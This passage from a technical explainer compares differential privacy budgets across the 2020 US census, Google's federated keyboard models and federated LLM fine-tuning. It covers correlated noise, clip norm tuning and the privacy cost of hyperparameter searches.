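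According to Muralidhar and Ruggles, the Bureau first chose an ε of 4.2. It applied the new method to the 2010 census and released the result as a demonstration dataset so that users could check its accuracy. Users responded very negatively. The Bureau raised ε to 10.61 for a second demonstration, which users also received badly, then to 19.41 for a third, and finally settled on 39.91 for individual demographic data.

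Other accounts give 17.14, but the figures mostly cover different data. In June 2021 the Bureau announced a total of 19.61 for the redistricting data, the first detailed release, with 17.14 for the tables on people and 2.47 for those on housing. The figure of 19.41 is probably a misprint, because Muralidhar and Ruggles give 19.61 in their own table. They don't name the release that 39.91 applies to. It probably belongs to the more detailed tables on age, sex and households that came out in 2023, and if so it doesn't replace the 2021 figure.

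Demographers and other social scientists objected mainly to the loss of accuracy. Muralidhar and Ruggles describe tables showing blocks with children but no adults, or with residents but no households. They also object to the reason for the change. In their account, the Bureau claimed to have matched 97% of people to a commercial database, but only 17.4% are unique in their block by sex and age group, so most of the matches must have been random picks among people who look identical in the data. They conclude that the 2020 tables offer neither accuracy nor privacy, since at ε = 39.91 the factor e^ε is about 2 × 10¹⁷.

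Desfontaines defends the Bureau in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, a June 2026 post on the Ted blog, arguing that DP kept the statistics more useful than the other methods that stopped the reconstruction attack. Desfontaines adds that the Bureau chose its parameters to preserve as much usefulness as it could at an acceptable level of privacy. Both accounts agree that the need for accuracy pushed ε up. The final values reflect how much error users would accept, so citing the census as a precedent doesn't show that an ε of 17 or 39 is safe.

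### The order of June 2026

The dispute over accuracy has since ended the method's use in these statistics. On 4 June 2026 the US Secretary of Commerce issued an order, DAO 216-26, that bans "noise infusion" from all statistics of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The agencies must prefer coarsening (rounding, grouping or publishing ranges) and may suppress figures only as a last resort.

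The order's stated aim is to give the public accurate and objective information, and it promises a balance between accuracy and confidentiality. The Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by the White House budget director, Russell Vought, also argues in support of the order that DP would make it impossible to determine individuals' citizenship status even if the census asked about it. In *An American privacy emergency*, a post co-signed by other researchers, Dwork (2026) replies that the law already forbids publishing data that identifies an individual. Dwork also calls the order politically motivated and argues that it bypassed required procedures.

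The opponents' technical argument is that coarsening can make data less precise and still reveal confidential figures. Dwork and the co-signatories imagine a county with two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. To hide single firms, the agency publishes only the combined employment in each town. But if one of the two firms in a town is a listed company that reports its own headcount, anyone can subtract that number from the total to get the other firm's.

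Besides DP, the order bans swapping and the noise that the Bureau has used in its workforce statistics since 2002. In *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), the Association of Public Data Users reported that the yearly results of the American Community Survey had been delayed indefinitely by August, and that even critics of the 2020 method are worried about the order. Wang (2026) reported in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* that the public may get less data for redistricting.

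The order does not apply to hospitals or machine learning, but it weakens the census as a precedent because the department that once approved the privacy budget now rejects noise of any size.

### Why a census budget does not fit a hospital model

The zCDP formulas convert the Bureau's ε of 17.14 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ to about 13 at δ = 10⁻⁵, almost the same as the heart model's 13.4. But the same ε reduces accuracy by different amounts in the two settings and protects different information.

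The same amount of noise reduces accuracy less when the data cover more people. As with the simple counts discussed earlier, noise that would hide the true count for a city block can be negligible for a whole state. The geriatric centre, with 1,270 patients, is closer in size to the block. It must also add noise to all 2,600 model parameters at every training step, whereas one person changes only a few of the counts in a table. Apple can tolerate heavy noise on each phone because it averages a very large number of reports.

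The census also differs from the heart-risk model in what must be kept secret. It tries to count everyone, so learning that someone is in it reveals nothing, and only the answers are confidential. But knowing that a person is in a cardiology centre's training data reveals that they were referred for heart trouble, so membership inference is already a disclosure.

A census happens once a decade, while a consortium may retrain its model every year as new patients arrive. Each retraining uses more of the privacy budget of every patient who stays in the data. Two runs with the heart study's settings would raise ε from 13.4 to about 20 or more, at the edge of the range that Tertulino and Alencar themselves call weak.

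A consortium could still copy the Bureau's process. The Bureau released demonstration data at several budgets and let the people who depended on the statistics say where the errors became unacceptable. Hospitals could do the same with a public dataset, provided they also attack each trial model. The Bureau's consultation showed data users the errors clearly, but the people in the data got no comparable measure of their risk, and ε rose at every step.

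## Google's keyboard models, 2022 to 2026

The privacy budgets for Google's keyboard models have mostly fallen, whereas the census budget rose each time data users complained about accuracy. For the model that suggests the next word to people typing Spanish in Spain, ε fell from 8.9 in 2022 to 5.37 in 2023 and 3.42 in 2024. Google has published the settings behind these figures, making its keyboard the best-documented use of DP in federated learning.

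Google's keyboard, Gboard, runs small language models on the phone. One suggests the next word and longer inline completions. Another re-ranks candidate words as the user types. In the 2023 versions, each is a recurrent network with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters. The unit of privacy is the device, and every ε in this section uses δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

### Why Google cannot sample phones at random

Randomly drawn cohorts would allow a small ε with little noise, as in the first section's example of a million users. Google's first keyboard model trained with noise, a Spanish one from 2020, had no meaningful formal guarantee because its cohorts were not random in the way the proof requires.

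The number of available phones also changes a great deal over time, because phones choose when to connect. McMahan and Thakurta (2022), in *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees*, give the example of a round that needs at least 1,000 phones when only 1,000 are available. The server can use them all, which leaves no random selection to hide who took part, or it can stop and wait. Researchers had designed a protocol in which phones check in at random times, but it would have required complex changes to Google's production system and depends on having many more phones than a round needs.

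### Noise that cancels over time

Google's solution was DP-FTRL (short for "differentially private follow-the-regularized-leader"), an algorithm that needs no random sampling. *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2021) proves its privacy guarantee for data that arrives in any order, even one chosen by an attacker. DP-FTRL uses the fact that the model depends on the sum of all updates so far, so noise added in one round does little harm if later rounds remove most of it from the sum.

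For example, suppose the server trains for two rounds and draws two independent lists of noise, Z₁ and Z₂, each with variance 1. Ordinary noisy averaging adds Z₁ in the first round and Z₂ in the second, so the noise in the sum of the rounds has variance 2. If the server instead adds Z₂ − ½Z₁ in the second round, half of the first noise cancels, and the noise in the sum is Z₂ + ½Z₁, which has variance 1.25.

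This weakens privacy somewhat. An attacker who sees both results can add half of the first to the second, which removes Z₁ and gives a second noisy view of the first-round updates, scaled by half. A phone that joined only the first round now has a privacy loss of 1² + 0.5² = 1.25 units of ρ, compared with 1 under independent noise. Raising the noise variance by 25% restores the guarantee, and the sum then has variance 1.56, still 22% less than 2.

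A phone that joins both rounds appears at strength 1 in the first look and 1.5 in the second, so it loses 1² + 1.5² = 3.25 units of privacy, compared with 2 for independent noise. Adding enough noise to restore the guarantee raises the variance of the sum to about 2.03, which erases the gain. Correlated noise therefore helps most when each phone joins rarely and its rounds are far apart.

DP-FTRL extends the idea to thousands of rounds through tree aggregation. The server groups the rounds into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and adds one independent draw of noise, with standard deviation zC, to the total of each block. To get the sum after round 7, it adds the noisy totals for rounds 1 to 4, rounds 5 and 6, and round 7, so the sum contains three draws of noise. After 1,900 rounds it needs only seven blocks. At z = 7, the noise in the sum then has a standard deviation of about 18.5C, compared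 with about 305C if the server had added independent noise in every round with the same z.

In exchange, each update appears in up to 11 blocks, and the proof assumes that the attacker sees all of these blocks. If one phone contributes to the same block k times, that block adds k²/(2z²) to ρ.

### Limits on how often a phone takes part

The guarantee therefore depends on three settings besides z and the number of rounds:

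- The report goal is the number of phones that must send an update before the server completes a round. It sets the minimum cohort size.
- The minimum separation is the smallest number of rounds between two contributions from the same phone.
- The maximum participations is the largest number of rounds that any one phone joins.

After contributing to training, each phone waits for a timer to run out before it can take part again. For the Spanish model of 2022, the timer was 24 hours. Training took 2,000 rounds over six days with 6,500 phones per round, so one phone could contribute up to six times, with at least 313 rounds between contributions. For the 2023 version, Xu and colleagues set the timer to 144 hours. The minimum gap rose to 526 rounds, and each phone could contribute at most three times over 1,900 rounds.

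These numbers are enough to reproduce the 2023 budget by hand. In the worst case, a phone's first two contributions both fall in the block covering rounds 1 to 1,024, which adds 2² = 4 units. Each also lies in ten smaller blocks, adding 20. The third comes after round 1,024, and training stopped before the second block of that size was complete, so it lies in only ten blocks and adds 10. The total is 34. Dividing by 2z² = 98 gives ρ = 0.35, the value Xu and colleagues report. The same count for the 2022 model gives 79 units and ρ = 0.81, which also matches the published figure.

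Independent noise would need a z of only 0.42 to leave the same 18.5C in the sum, but three participations would then give ρ = 8.3, more than 20 times the tree's ρ.

It is easy to miscount how often one person contributes. Kairouz and colleagues had to correct the conference version of their paper because they had overlooked that one person can contribute to the same block more than once. After the correction, DP-FTRL still beat DP-SGD without privacy amplification from sampling at every privacy level they tested. It also beat DP-SGD with amplification at large ε, although the crossover moved to a larger ε for long training runs.

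### Better patterns of cancellation

Matrix factorization searches for a better pattern of noise cancellation than the fixed one in tree aggregation. Let X be the list of updates, one row per round, and let A be the matrix that turns them into running sums. The designer splits A into two factors, A = BC, adds independent noise Z to CX and multiplies the result by B. This gives AX + BZ, the true running sums plus some noise. C determines how exposed each phone is, and B determines how much noise reaches the sums. Independent noise and the tree are both special cases, so a computer can search for a factorization better than either.

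*(Amplified) Banded Matrix Factorization* (Choquette-Choo et al., 2023) limits C to a narrow band of non-zero entries, which lets phones take part several times on a schedule that a real fleet can follow. Google adopted the method in production. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that this change alone lowered ε for the Spanish model from 5.37 to 3.42.

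The search requires good estimates of the number of rounds and the separation before training starts, and the separation depends on how quickly phones become available. If the real separation is shorter than the estimate, the advantage shrinks quickly. The server must also store hundreds of past noise lists, each as long as the model. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) proposes a design called BLT (buffered linear Toeplitz) that needs only about four lists. Old noise fades from each list at a different rate, and in every round the server subtracts a fraction of each list from the fresh noise.

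At ε = 2, the banded method predicted 23.2% of next words correctly on a public collection of Stack Overflow posts, compared with 23.1% for BLT and 22.5% for the best version of the tree. The difference was larger in production, where the tree gave ρ = 0.94 and next-word accuracy of 5.80% for Indonesian, and BLT gave ρ = 0.20 and 5.87%. Pillutla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, cover the whole family of methods at book length.

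### The 2023 recipe

Xu and colleagues report choosing the settings for a new model as follows, apart from tuning the clip norm and learning rate.

1. Pretrain the model on public text.
2. Simulate training with a small cohort on a similar public dataset, and find the largest noise multiplier that still meets the quality target.
3. Raise the cohort and the noise multiplier in proportion until the estimated ρ is low enough or the system cannot handle more phones. If ρ is still too high, keep the largest cohort, add more noise and accept a worse model.
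4. Divide the estimated population by the report goal to get the longest possible separation, and set the timer to come close to it.
5. Train the model, read the actual separation and participations from the records, and calculate ρ.

For the keyboard, Google used simulations on Stack Overflow posts to choose z = 7 with 6,500 phones, and it used that pair for all twenty models in the 2023 results. The third step depends on the finding, described earlier, that 500 phones with z = 0.54 train about as good a model as 6,500 phones with z = 7. With 500 phones per round, a Spanish phone would join at most once in 1,900 rounds, but the tree's ρ would still be 11/(2 × 0.54²), or 18.9. That is an ε of about 60, compared with 5.37 for the larger cohort. The larger cohort requires 13 times as much computing on people's phones.

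A rough formula shows what the recipe depends on. Let N be the population, m the cohort, T the number of rounds and L the number of block sizes. A phone joins about Tm/N rounds, and each costs about L/(2z²). If κ is the ratio z/m that the simulations allow, then z = κm and

ρ ≈ TL/(2κ²Nm).

Doubling the population, doubling the cohort, or halving the number of rounds halves ρ. For the Spanish model, the formula gives 0.33, close to the true 0.35. The formula assumes that the timer keeps contributions as far apart as possible, and it leaves out the extra privacy loss when two contributions share a block, so most real values are higher.

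Pretraining on public data lowers ρ by reducing T, the number of training rounds. Google used C4, a collection of public web pages in many languages. For British English, pretraining saved about 1,000 rounds in reaching the same quality at the same noise. If the Spanish model had needed 1,000 more rounds, its ρ would have been about 0.85 by the block count, instead of 0.35. The benefit levels off with more pretraining, so Google uses only half of C4. Accuracy can drop for the first few rounds after the switch to keyboard data. The privacy guarantee covers only the data on phones, so it doesn't protect people whose writing appears in C4.

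In this recipe, the privacy budget results from the other choices. Google does have a privacy target in the third step, but it chooses the noise-to-cohort ratio for model quality, and the fleet of phones determines the rest. Product quality can also determine when training stops, as it did for the Spanish model. Google trained that model past round 1,240 because its inline completions were still improving, although its next-word suggestions were about as good as they would get. The completions appeared 4.2% more often than with the 2022 model at round 1,240 and 9.5% more often at round 1,900. By the block count, the extra rounds raised ρ only from about 0.33 to 0.35, because no phone had to join a fourth time.

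### The budgets that came out

For the 2023 next-word models, ρ ranged from 0.25 to 1.86, or ε from 4.49 to 13.69. The table shows seven of them. The second-to-last column gives the separation that the estimated population would have allowed with 6,500 phones per round.

| Next-word model | Phones (millions) | Rounds | Participations | Separation | Longest possible | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
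| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 | 530 | 8 | 54 | 127 | 1.86 |
| German | 3.24 | 930 | 4 | 212 | 498 | 0.48 |
| Spanish, Spain | 4.21 | 1,900 | 3 | 526 | 647 | 0.35 |
| English, India | 7.72 | 1,290 | 6 | 170 | 1,187 | 1.14 |
| English, US (48-hour timer) | 13 | 2,800 | 7 | 371 | 2,000 | 1.31 |
| English, US (144-hour timer) | 15 | 1,360 | 2 | 622 | 2,307 | 0.25 |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 | 3,600 | 3 | 909 | 2,553 | 0.45 |

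Models trained on larger populations generally got stronger guarantees, but population was not the only factor. India's model had a ρ more than twice as high as Germany's, even though India has more than twice as many phones, because its phones rejoined training after as few as 170 rounds. For US English, a longer timer and half as many rounds cut ρ to about a fifth of its previous value. Google cannot set every timer to the maximum, because training stalls when too few phones are eligible, and the speed of training is hard to predict.

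The second US model and one of the Spanish models also used secure aggregation, which made training notably slower.

The re-ranking models had ε between 5.13 and 9.56. The Russian model, with about 6.6 million phones, had the strongest guarantee, and the model for Portugal had the weakest.

Google judged quality through live tests against the previous model. In five European languages, private neural networks replaced n-gram models, which predict the next word from counts of short word sequences. People picked the suggestions 3.3% to 8.3% more often, and accuracy rose by 7.7% to 12.5%. In the US, Brazil, India and Mexico, the private networks replaced neural networks trained without DP. The pick rate there changed by between −0.39% and +0.19%, and accuracy rose by 0.1% to 0.4%. With the new re-ranking models, people corrected 0.7% to 2.0% fewer words and typed 0.3% to 0.8% faster.

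These tests show that users lost almost nothing in the switch. They don't isolate how much the noise hurt performance, because that would require a second model trained the same way without noise.

### Reaching an ε of 1

By February 2024 Google had launched more than 30 keyboard models with DP. The lowest ε was 0.994, reached by a Portuguese model for Brazil and a Spanish model trained across several Latin American countries. According to Xu and Zhang, Google reached this ε for the Portuguese model by using matrix factorization, raising the cohort to more than 12,000 phones and letting each phone join at most twice in 2,000 rounds.

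Tests with BLT noise in Brazil suggest that larger cohorts can strengthen privacy with little change in accuracy, even though they make phones return sooner. With a typical cohort of 6,500 phones and z = 8.7, each phone joined once, ρ was 0.022 and ε was 1.25. With 12,000 phones and z = 16.1, some phones joined twice, but ρ fell to 0.014 and ε to 0.98. Next-word accuracy stayed at about 14%.

Portugal had only about 830,000 phones, which supported a cohort of 3,000, and ρ was 1.11 after 430 rounds. Doubling the cohort cut the separation from 92 rounds to 49. Google launched a re-ranking model from round 320 of that run, with ρ = 0.75 and ε = 8.19.

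By May 2025 Google had replaced every remaining federated keyboard model that lacked DP, but privacy budgets still varied widely by country. Among the re-ranking models launched with BLT noise, ε was 1.23 in Brazil, 4 in Spain and 11.58 in Mexico, a ninefold range for the same product and method. Mexico's ε was higher than Spain's even though Mexico has about 10 million phones to Spain's 4 million.

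### Training inside secure hardware

These are all central DP guarantees, so users had to trust Google's server to add the noise. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) lists the server's safeguards, including access controls, code review and a separate team that runs the training service. Outsiders could inspect the software on the phone but could not check what the server did. In 2024, Daly and colleagues called this inability to verify the server a main obstacle to wider use of federated learning, along with the difficulty of coordinating so many different devices.

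In October 2026, Google announced a system meant to solve both problems. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which is built on trusted execution environments. These are sealed areas of a processor that keep data secret from the machine's operator and can prove which software they are running.

1. Google publishes the training program in a public log, together with the software that will run it.
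2. Each phone checks the log, encrypts its training data and uploads it once. The encryption ties the data to the published program.
3. A key service, which itself runs in secure hardware, releases the decryption key only to secure machines that run that program.
4. Those machines do all the training, clipping and noise. Only the noisy model comes out.

The typing data now leaves the phone in a form that Google cannot read. Google now defines federated learning by participants' control over their data and over which programs may use it, rather than by where the data stays.

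A crash can weaken the privacy guarantee if the machine repeats a round with fresh noise, because an observer who gets both noisy versions of the result can average some of the noise away. The key service therefore records the last result that left the secure hardware and blocks any restart from an earlier point. For example, a program that releases a model every ten rounds and fails in round 206 can resume from the end of any round from 200 to 205, but no earlier.

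### What the new system does to the budget

Once the phones have uploaded their data, training no longer has to wait for them, and the program can use every upload equally often and space the repeats as far apart as possible. Because this spacing is known in advance, the noise can be designed for that exact schedule. Daly and colleagues compared the two systems on an English model after 5,000 rounds with 6,500 phones per round.

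| | Old system | Secure hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum participations | 8 | 3 |
| Minimum separation (rounds) | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier needed for ρ = 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |

The new system needs 46% less noise for the same guarantee. Since ρ scales with 1/z², the old system would have had a ρ of about 0.79 at the lower noise level. The real advantage is somewhat larger, because noise designed for rarer participation also harms the model less at the same z.

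The separation between participations follows from the 11.8 million uploads, which can fill about 1,820 rounds before anyone has to participate again. A fourth participation would begin only after about 5,470 rounds. Daly and colleagues advise stopping just before the maximum number of participations rises by one, because the required noise jumps with each increase.

In 2023 Google chose the noise first and calculated ρ after training. In the new program, it sets a target ρ first, then counts the uploads and calculates the noise needed to meet the target. Daly and colleagues do not tie the target of 0.232 to any particular attack.

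The new system also reaches more people. For a Japanese model, 35.5 million phones were available to the old system over 38 days, but it used data from only 8.5 million. Another 20.5 million never received any work, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it. Phones that were often available, or available at unpopular hours, were more likely to take part. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them.

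In a live test on English, with 3.5 million phones in each group, Google compared its best new model, which had ρ = 0.215, with a model that had ρ = 0.641 after adjustment to the same type of noise. Judging by Google's conversions for similar values, these correspond to ε of about 4 and about 7.5. Typing speed and the share of words people corrected did not change noticeably. The new model took three weeks to train instead of two months.

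Daly and colleagues tried only one configuration per model, so better settings may exist. They could also claim a smaller ρ if Google could not see which encrypted uploads enter each round, because they could then count the privacy added by random sampling. They suggest hiding this by shuffling the uploads or fetching more than each round needs.

### Where the approach stops

The published guarantee depends on the hardware working correctly. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, which describes an earlier use of the same approach, makes its guarantees conditional on chips from AMD, Intel and others working correctly. Daly and colleagues acknowledge known weaknesses in current chips. A serious break would also expose more than under the old system, because the secure machines handle what people typed, while the old server received only model updates.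 To limit that risk, the decryption keys expire after a set time, such as 30 days.

The largest model trained this way so far has 10 million parameters. Larger models would probably need graphics processors inside the secure machines and faster links between those machines. They would also need more phones or a larger privacy budget, because the norm of the noise vector grows with the number of parameters.

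Most of the recipe requires millions of clients. A consortium of five hospitals cannot enlarge its cohort, and if every hospital joins every round, the separation between a hospital's participations is one round. Correlated noise gave no benefit in that case in the two-round example. It can still be useful inside each hospital, where the unit of privacy is one patient. DP-FTRL's guarantee holds for any order of records, so a hospital that shuffles its data could report a valid ε without the random batches that DP-SGD requires.

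Each published budget also covers only one training run. A phone in Spain may have contributed to the next-word model of 2022 (ρ = 0.81), its 2023 successor (0.35) and the 2023 re-ranking model (0.89). The ρ values add up to 2.05, or an ε of about 16 by the zCDP conversion formula.

The 2023 figures leave out the trial runs that Google used to choose learning rates and clip norms, and the live tests that helped it pick the final version of each model. Xu and colleagues describe the tuning as modest and note that the best settings were similar across languages, so later models may need little tuning, but an organisation training its first model lacks that experience.

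## Tuning federated fine-tuning of a language model

An organisation without Google's experience has to find its settings by trial and error, and a large language model adds more settings to tune. In *DP-FedLoRA*, Xu, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, with noise in a simulated federation. Their results depended on ε, the clip norm, the number of parameters trained and how the noise was added to the model.

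### Training a small part of the model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does this without changing the original weights. For an m × n weight matrix, it learns a correction BA, where B is m × r, A is r × n, and the rank r is small. A typical weight matrix in LLaMA-2-7B is 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million weights. At rank 32, A and B together have 262,144 parameters, 64 times fewer. The length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so with the same noise per parameter, the vector is an eighth as long.

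In DP-FedLoRA, each client trains its own LoRA matrices A and B, clips each to a norm of at most C, adds Gaussian noise to both and sends them to the server. Clients add the noise themselves because the method assumes the server's operator may try to infer their data from what they send. The server stacks the matrices so that the shared correction equals the sum of the clients' corrections.

The simulation had 20 clients and used 20,000 examples from Alpaca-GPT-4, a set of instructions and answers generated by OpenAI's GPT-4. In each of 200 rounds, the server picked two clients at random. Each trained for ten local rounds at rank 32.

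With a clip norm of 0.1, training was noisy and unstable at ε = 5 and ε = 10, and the loss fell as ε rose to 25. With a clip norm of 1, the loss was higher at every ε. At ε = 15, raising the clip norm from 0.1 towards 1 steadily increased the loss. Xu, Shrestha and colleagues therefore used ε = 25 and a clip norm of 0.1 for their main results. Both values lie at the edge of the range they tried, so an even smaller clip norm might have worked better.

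| Federated averaging | No noise | ε = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.6% | 42.5% |
| BBH (reasoning) | 39.0% | 38.5% |
| CRASS (counterfactual reasoning) | 38.1% | 22.7% |

Six other federated algorithms gave similar final results. For one of them, which uses momentum on the server, the loss jumped to about 8 in the early rounds before settling near 1, probably because momentum carries noise from one round into the next. On CRASS, the average drop across the seven algorithms was 13 points. Nearly all the CRASS scores are multiples of 1/44, which suggests the test has only 44 questions, so that drop may amount to about six answers.

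### Noise that multiplies

Adding noise to A and B separately has a cost that the parameter count hides. If β and α are the noise in the two matrices, the server receives

(B + β)(A + α) = BA + Bα + βA + βα.

The noise terms cancel out on average, but their variance remains. Xu, Shrestha and colleagues measured a total variance of 37.9 at rank 8, 151.5 at rank 32 and 605.8 at rank 128, so it doubles whenever the rank doubles. They do not state their δ, but these figures almost exactly match the βα term for two clients and one weight matrix at δ = 10⁻⁵.

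A variance of 151.5 means that the noise in the correction has a norm of about 12. Each client's clipped product BA has a norm of at most 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so two clients contribute at most 0.02 per round, and the noise is more than 600 times as large. Spread over 16.8 million weights, the noise changes each one by only about 0.003, which a pretrained model may tolerate. The private model's scores may therefore come mostly from the original LLaMA. The results do not include LLaMA's scores before fine-tuning, which would settle this.

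### What ε = 25 guarantees

At ε = 25, one contribution can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to about 72 billion. An attacker who starts with a 1% suspicion could become almost certain, so the guarantee is very weak. The bound is still finite, and later versions can improve on it.

Even this bound does not cover the whole run. Xu, Shrestha and colleagues calculate the noise with the classical Gaussian formula, which is valid only for ε below 1, and apply it to each matrix separately. At δ = 10⁻⁵ their noise multiplier is about 0.19, which by the zCDP formula gives an ε of about 38 for one matrix in one round. A client sends two matrices per round and joins about 20 of the 200 rounds. Random selection adds no privacy against the server, because the server picks the clients, so the total ε is about 690. The same calculation gives about 53 for the strictest setting, labelled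 ε = 5. Both totals are higher if the clients clip each layer's matrices separately.

The unit of privacy is also unclear. The stated goal is to hide a single example in a client's data, but the client clips its finished matrix rather than each example's contribution to it. Changing one example can therefore alter the matrix by up to 2C, as under the replace-one convention, while the noise is scaled for a change of only C. Noise at that scale fits a different guarantee, which hides whether a client sent its matrix or a block of zeros.

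### The clip norm dilemma

Raising the clip norm tenfold makes the noise in A and B ten times stronger and the noise in their product a hundred times stronger. The increase helps only if the clients' matrices have norms above the old limit. A clip norm that is too low distorts the average through the clipping error described earlier.

In DP-SGD, a wide range of clip norms C usually works, because the learning rate can compensate. If every gradient is longer than C, halving C halves both the clipped gradients and the noise, and doubling the learning rate restores the same step. Ponomareva and colleagues reproduce an image-classification experiment in which the best accuracy was 11% to 12% at every clip norm from 0.001 to 1, as long as the learning rate rose to match. Accuracy was about 9% at C = 10 and 0.3% at C = 100. Once C exceeds the length of the gradients, raising it further only adds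 noise.

They suggest finding the clip norm with the noise switched off. The developer trains at several values of C, spaced by factors of ten, and picks the smallest one that reduces accuracy only slightly. The developer then turns on the noise and tunes the learning rate. When in doubt, the smaller clip norm is safer.

The best settings do not carry over well from one project to another. Many researchers tune only the learning rate and keep a standard clip norm and batch size. *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) tests this practice on an image dataset and finds that no single clip norm or batch size is best for every model and budget. Stronger pretrained models and easier datasets work best with a smaller clip norm.

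### Letting the clip norm adjust itself

Adaptive clipping replaces the search for a clip norm with a running estimate. Each client reports one extra bit, which is 1 if its update is no longer than the current clip norm. The server adds noise to the sum of these bits and compares the resulting share of ones with a target, usually one half. If 70% of the updates are within the clip norm, it is too high, and the server would lower it by about 4% with the settings Google used on its keyboard models.

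The extra bits use almost none of the privacy budget in a large cohort. With 6,500 phones, Google's formula raises the noise multiplier only from 7 to about 7.0004. With five hospitals, the same relative accuracy would require noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 on a count of five, and the bits alone would use more privacy budget than a round of training at z = 1.

Adaptive clipping is also hard to combine with DP-FTRL, whose correlated noise needs a fixed clip norm. Xu and colleagues at Google restarted the noise at round 128 and every 1,024 rounds after that, and changed the clip norm only at a restart. With this method, the German next-word model made no progress in the first 1,000 rounds. Xu and colleagues do not explain why, but one possibility is that a bad clip norm stayed in force from round 128 until the next restart at round 1,152. On the British English model, they avoided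 the problem by starting with a small clip norm, because a large one adds heavy noise at the start.

The British run caught up with the run that used a fixed clip norm, but its privacy guarantee was slightly weaker. Overall, Xu and colleagues found that a fixed clip norm gave similar or slightly better models and was more robust with large cohorts. They now see adaptive clipping mainly as a way to estimate a good fixed value. For the British model, the estimate settled, and they fixed the clip norm at 5.

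*DP-LAC* (2026) proposes an adaptive method for federated fine-tuning of language models that has no extra settings. Its main advantage is that it saves time by needing only one training run. Older methods needed 5 to 15 complete runs to tune with five candidate values per setting, and each run took 7 to 11 hours on five large GPUs. When the privacy budget used for tuning is counted, DP-LAC's accuracy is the best or second best of the methods compared.

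### Why trial runs spend privacy

Every trial on private data uses the same people's records. Even if the developer deletes the trial models, the chosen settings depend on the trial results and can reveal information about the data. Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, show this with a simple classifier trained on 40 artificial points. Raising one setting only reduced accuracy until they added eight outliers, which moved its best value to about 8. Anyone who learns the chosen value can therefore guess whether the outliers were in the data.

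The privacy losses of ten trials at ε = 1 add up to ε = 10. Papernot and Steinke point out that, for some algorithms, publishing the best of a fixed number of runs does lose this much privacy. They reduce the loss substantially by making the number of runs random. The developer draws a number K from a suitable distribution, tries K randomly chosen settings and publishes only the best model. If each run satisfies ε-DP with δ = 0, the whole search satisfies 3ε-DP when K follows a geometric distribution and 2ε-DP when it follows a logarithmic one. Neither guarantee depends on the average number of runs.

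A short calculation shows why. Let q be the probability that one run scores worse than some model y. With a fixed number k of runs, y wins with probability

k × Pr[y] × q^(k−1).

One person's data can change Pr[y] by a factor of e^ε and each of the k − 1 factors q by another e^ε, so the total can reach e^(kε). With a geometric number of runs that averages 1/γ, y wins with probability

Pr[y] × γ / (γ + (1 − γ)(1 − q))².

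Now the person's data can change 1 − q by at most a factor of e^ε. The squared denominator therefore changes by at most a factor of e^(2ε), and the whole expression by at most e^(3ε). A developer who runs 100 trials on average at ε = 1 has a total ε of 3 instead of 100.

Noise-based training has a δ above zero, so the saving differs. Ponomareva and colleagues give an example with one million records, batches of 5,000, a noise multiplier of 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and one pass through the data per trial.

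| Search | Total ε | Chance of fewer than 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| One run, no search | 0.59 | |
| Exactly 100 trials, all counted | 4.62 | none |
| 100 on average, Poisson | 2.63 | negligible |
| 100 on average, geometric | 2.76 | 39% |
| 100 on average, logarithmic | 2.42 | 60% |

The logarithmic distribution uses the least privacy budget, but it often ends tuning early, and about 15% of the time it allows only one trial. The Poisson distribution is better here because it uses only slightly more budget and nearly always gives close to 100 trials.

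The method requires the developer to pick settings at random, but many modern tuning tools choose each trial's settings based on earlier results. Its lower privacy loss also assumes that nobody sees the losing models, whereas in federated training every participant receives the shared model during every trial. The lower figure therefore holds against an outsider who sees only the winning model, but against a curious hospital in the same consortium, the privacy losses from all the trials add up.

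Koskela and Kulkarni (2023) note in *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling* that earlier private tuning methods raise ε considerably. They reduce this increase by tuning on a random part of the data and extrapolating the best settings to the full set.

### How studies report the cost

Papernot and Steinke warn that tuning may double or triple ε, and suggest reporting one guarantee for the final run and another for the whole search. *Private and Stable Test-Time Adaptation with Differential Privacy* (2026) gives a similar estimate. Skipping the search risks choosing a setting with low accuracy. In the same study, most settings of one method gave 58% to 62% accuracy at ε = 10, but some gave less than 10%.

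Some researchers leave the privacy loss from hyperparameter tuning out of their reported guarantees. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) states that its search was not private and that its guarantees do not include it, on the grounds that the search would add the same privacy loss to every method compared. That is fair for ranking methods, but a hospital that copies the procedure would have a weaker guarantee than the reported ε suggests.

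Other papers count tuning against the privacy budget. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) describes a search that sets aside half of the budget for choosing the learning rate. The budget is measured in μ, the Gaussian scale from the first section, and the squares of μ values add. Using half on the search therefore leaves 87% for the final run, which needs only about 15% more noise than it would with the full budget.

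A third option is to tune on data that needs no protection. *Privately Fine-Tuned LLMs Preserve Temporal Dynamics in Tabular Data* (2026) reports tuning the learning rate and batch size on a synthetic dataset and reusing both everywhere else. If the settings are tuned on private data, the simple rule in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (2026) is to add the search's ε and δ to those of the final run.

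### The 2023 guide and what has overtaken it

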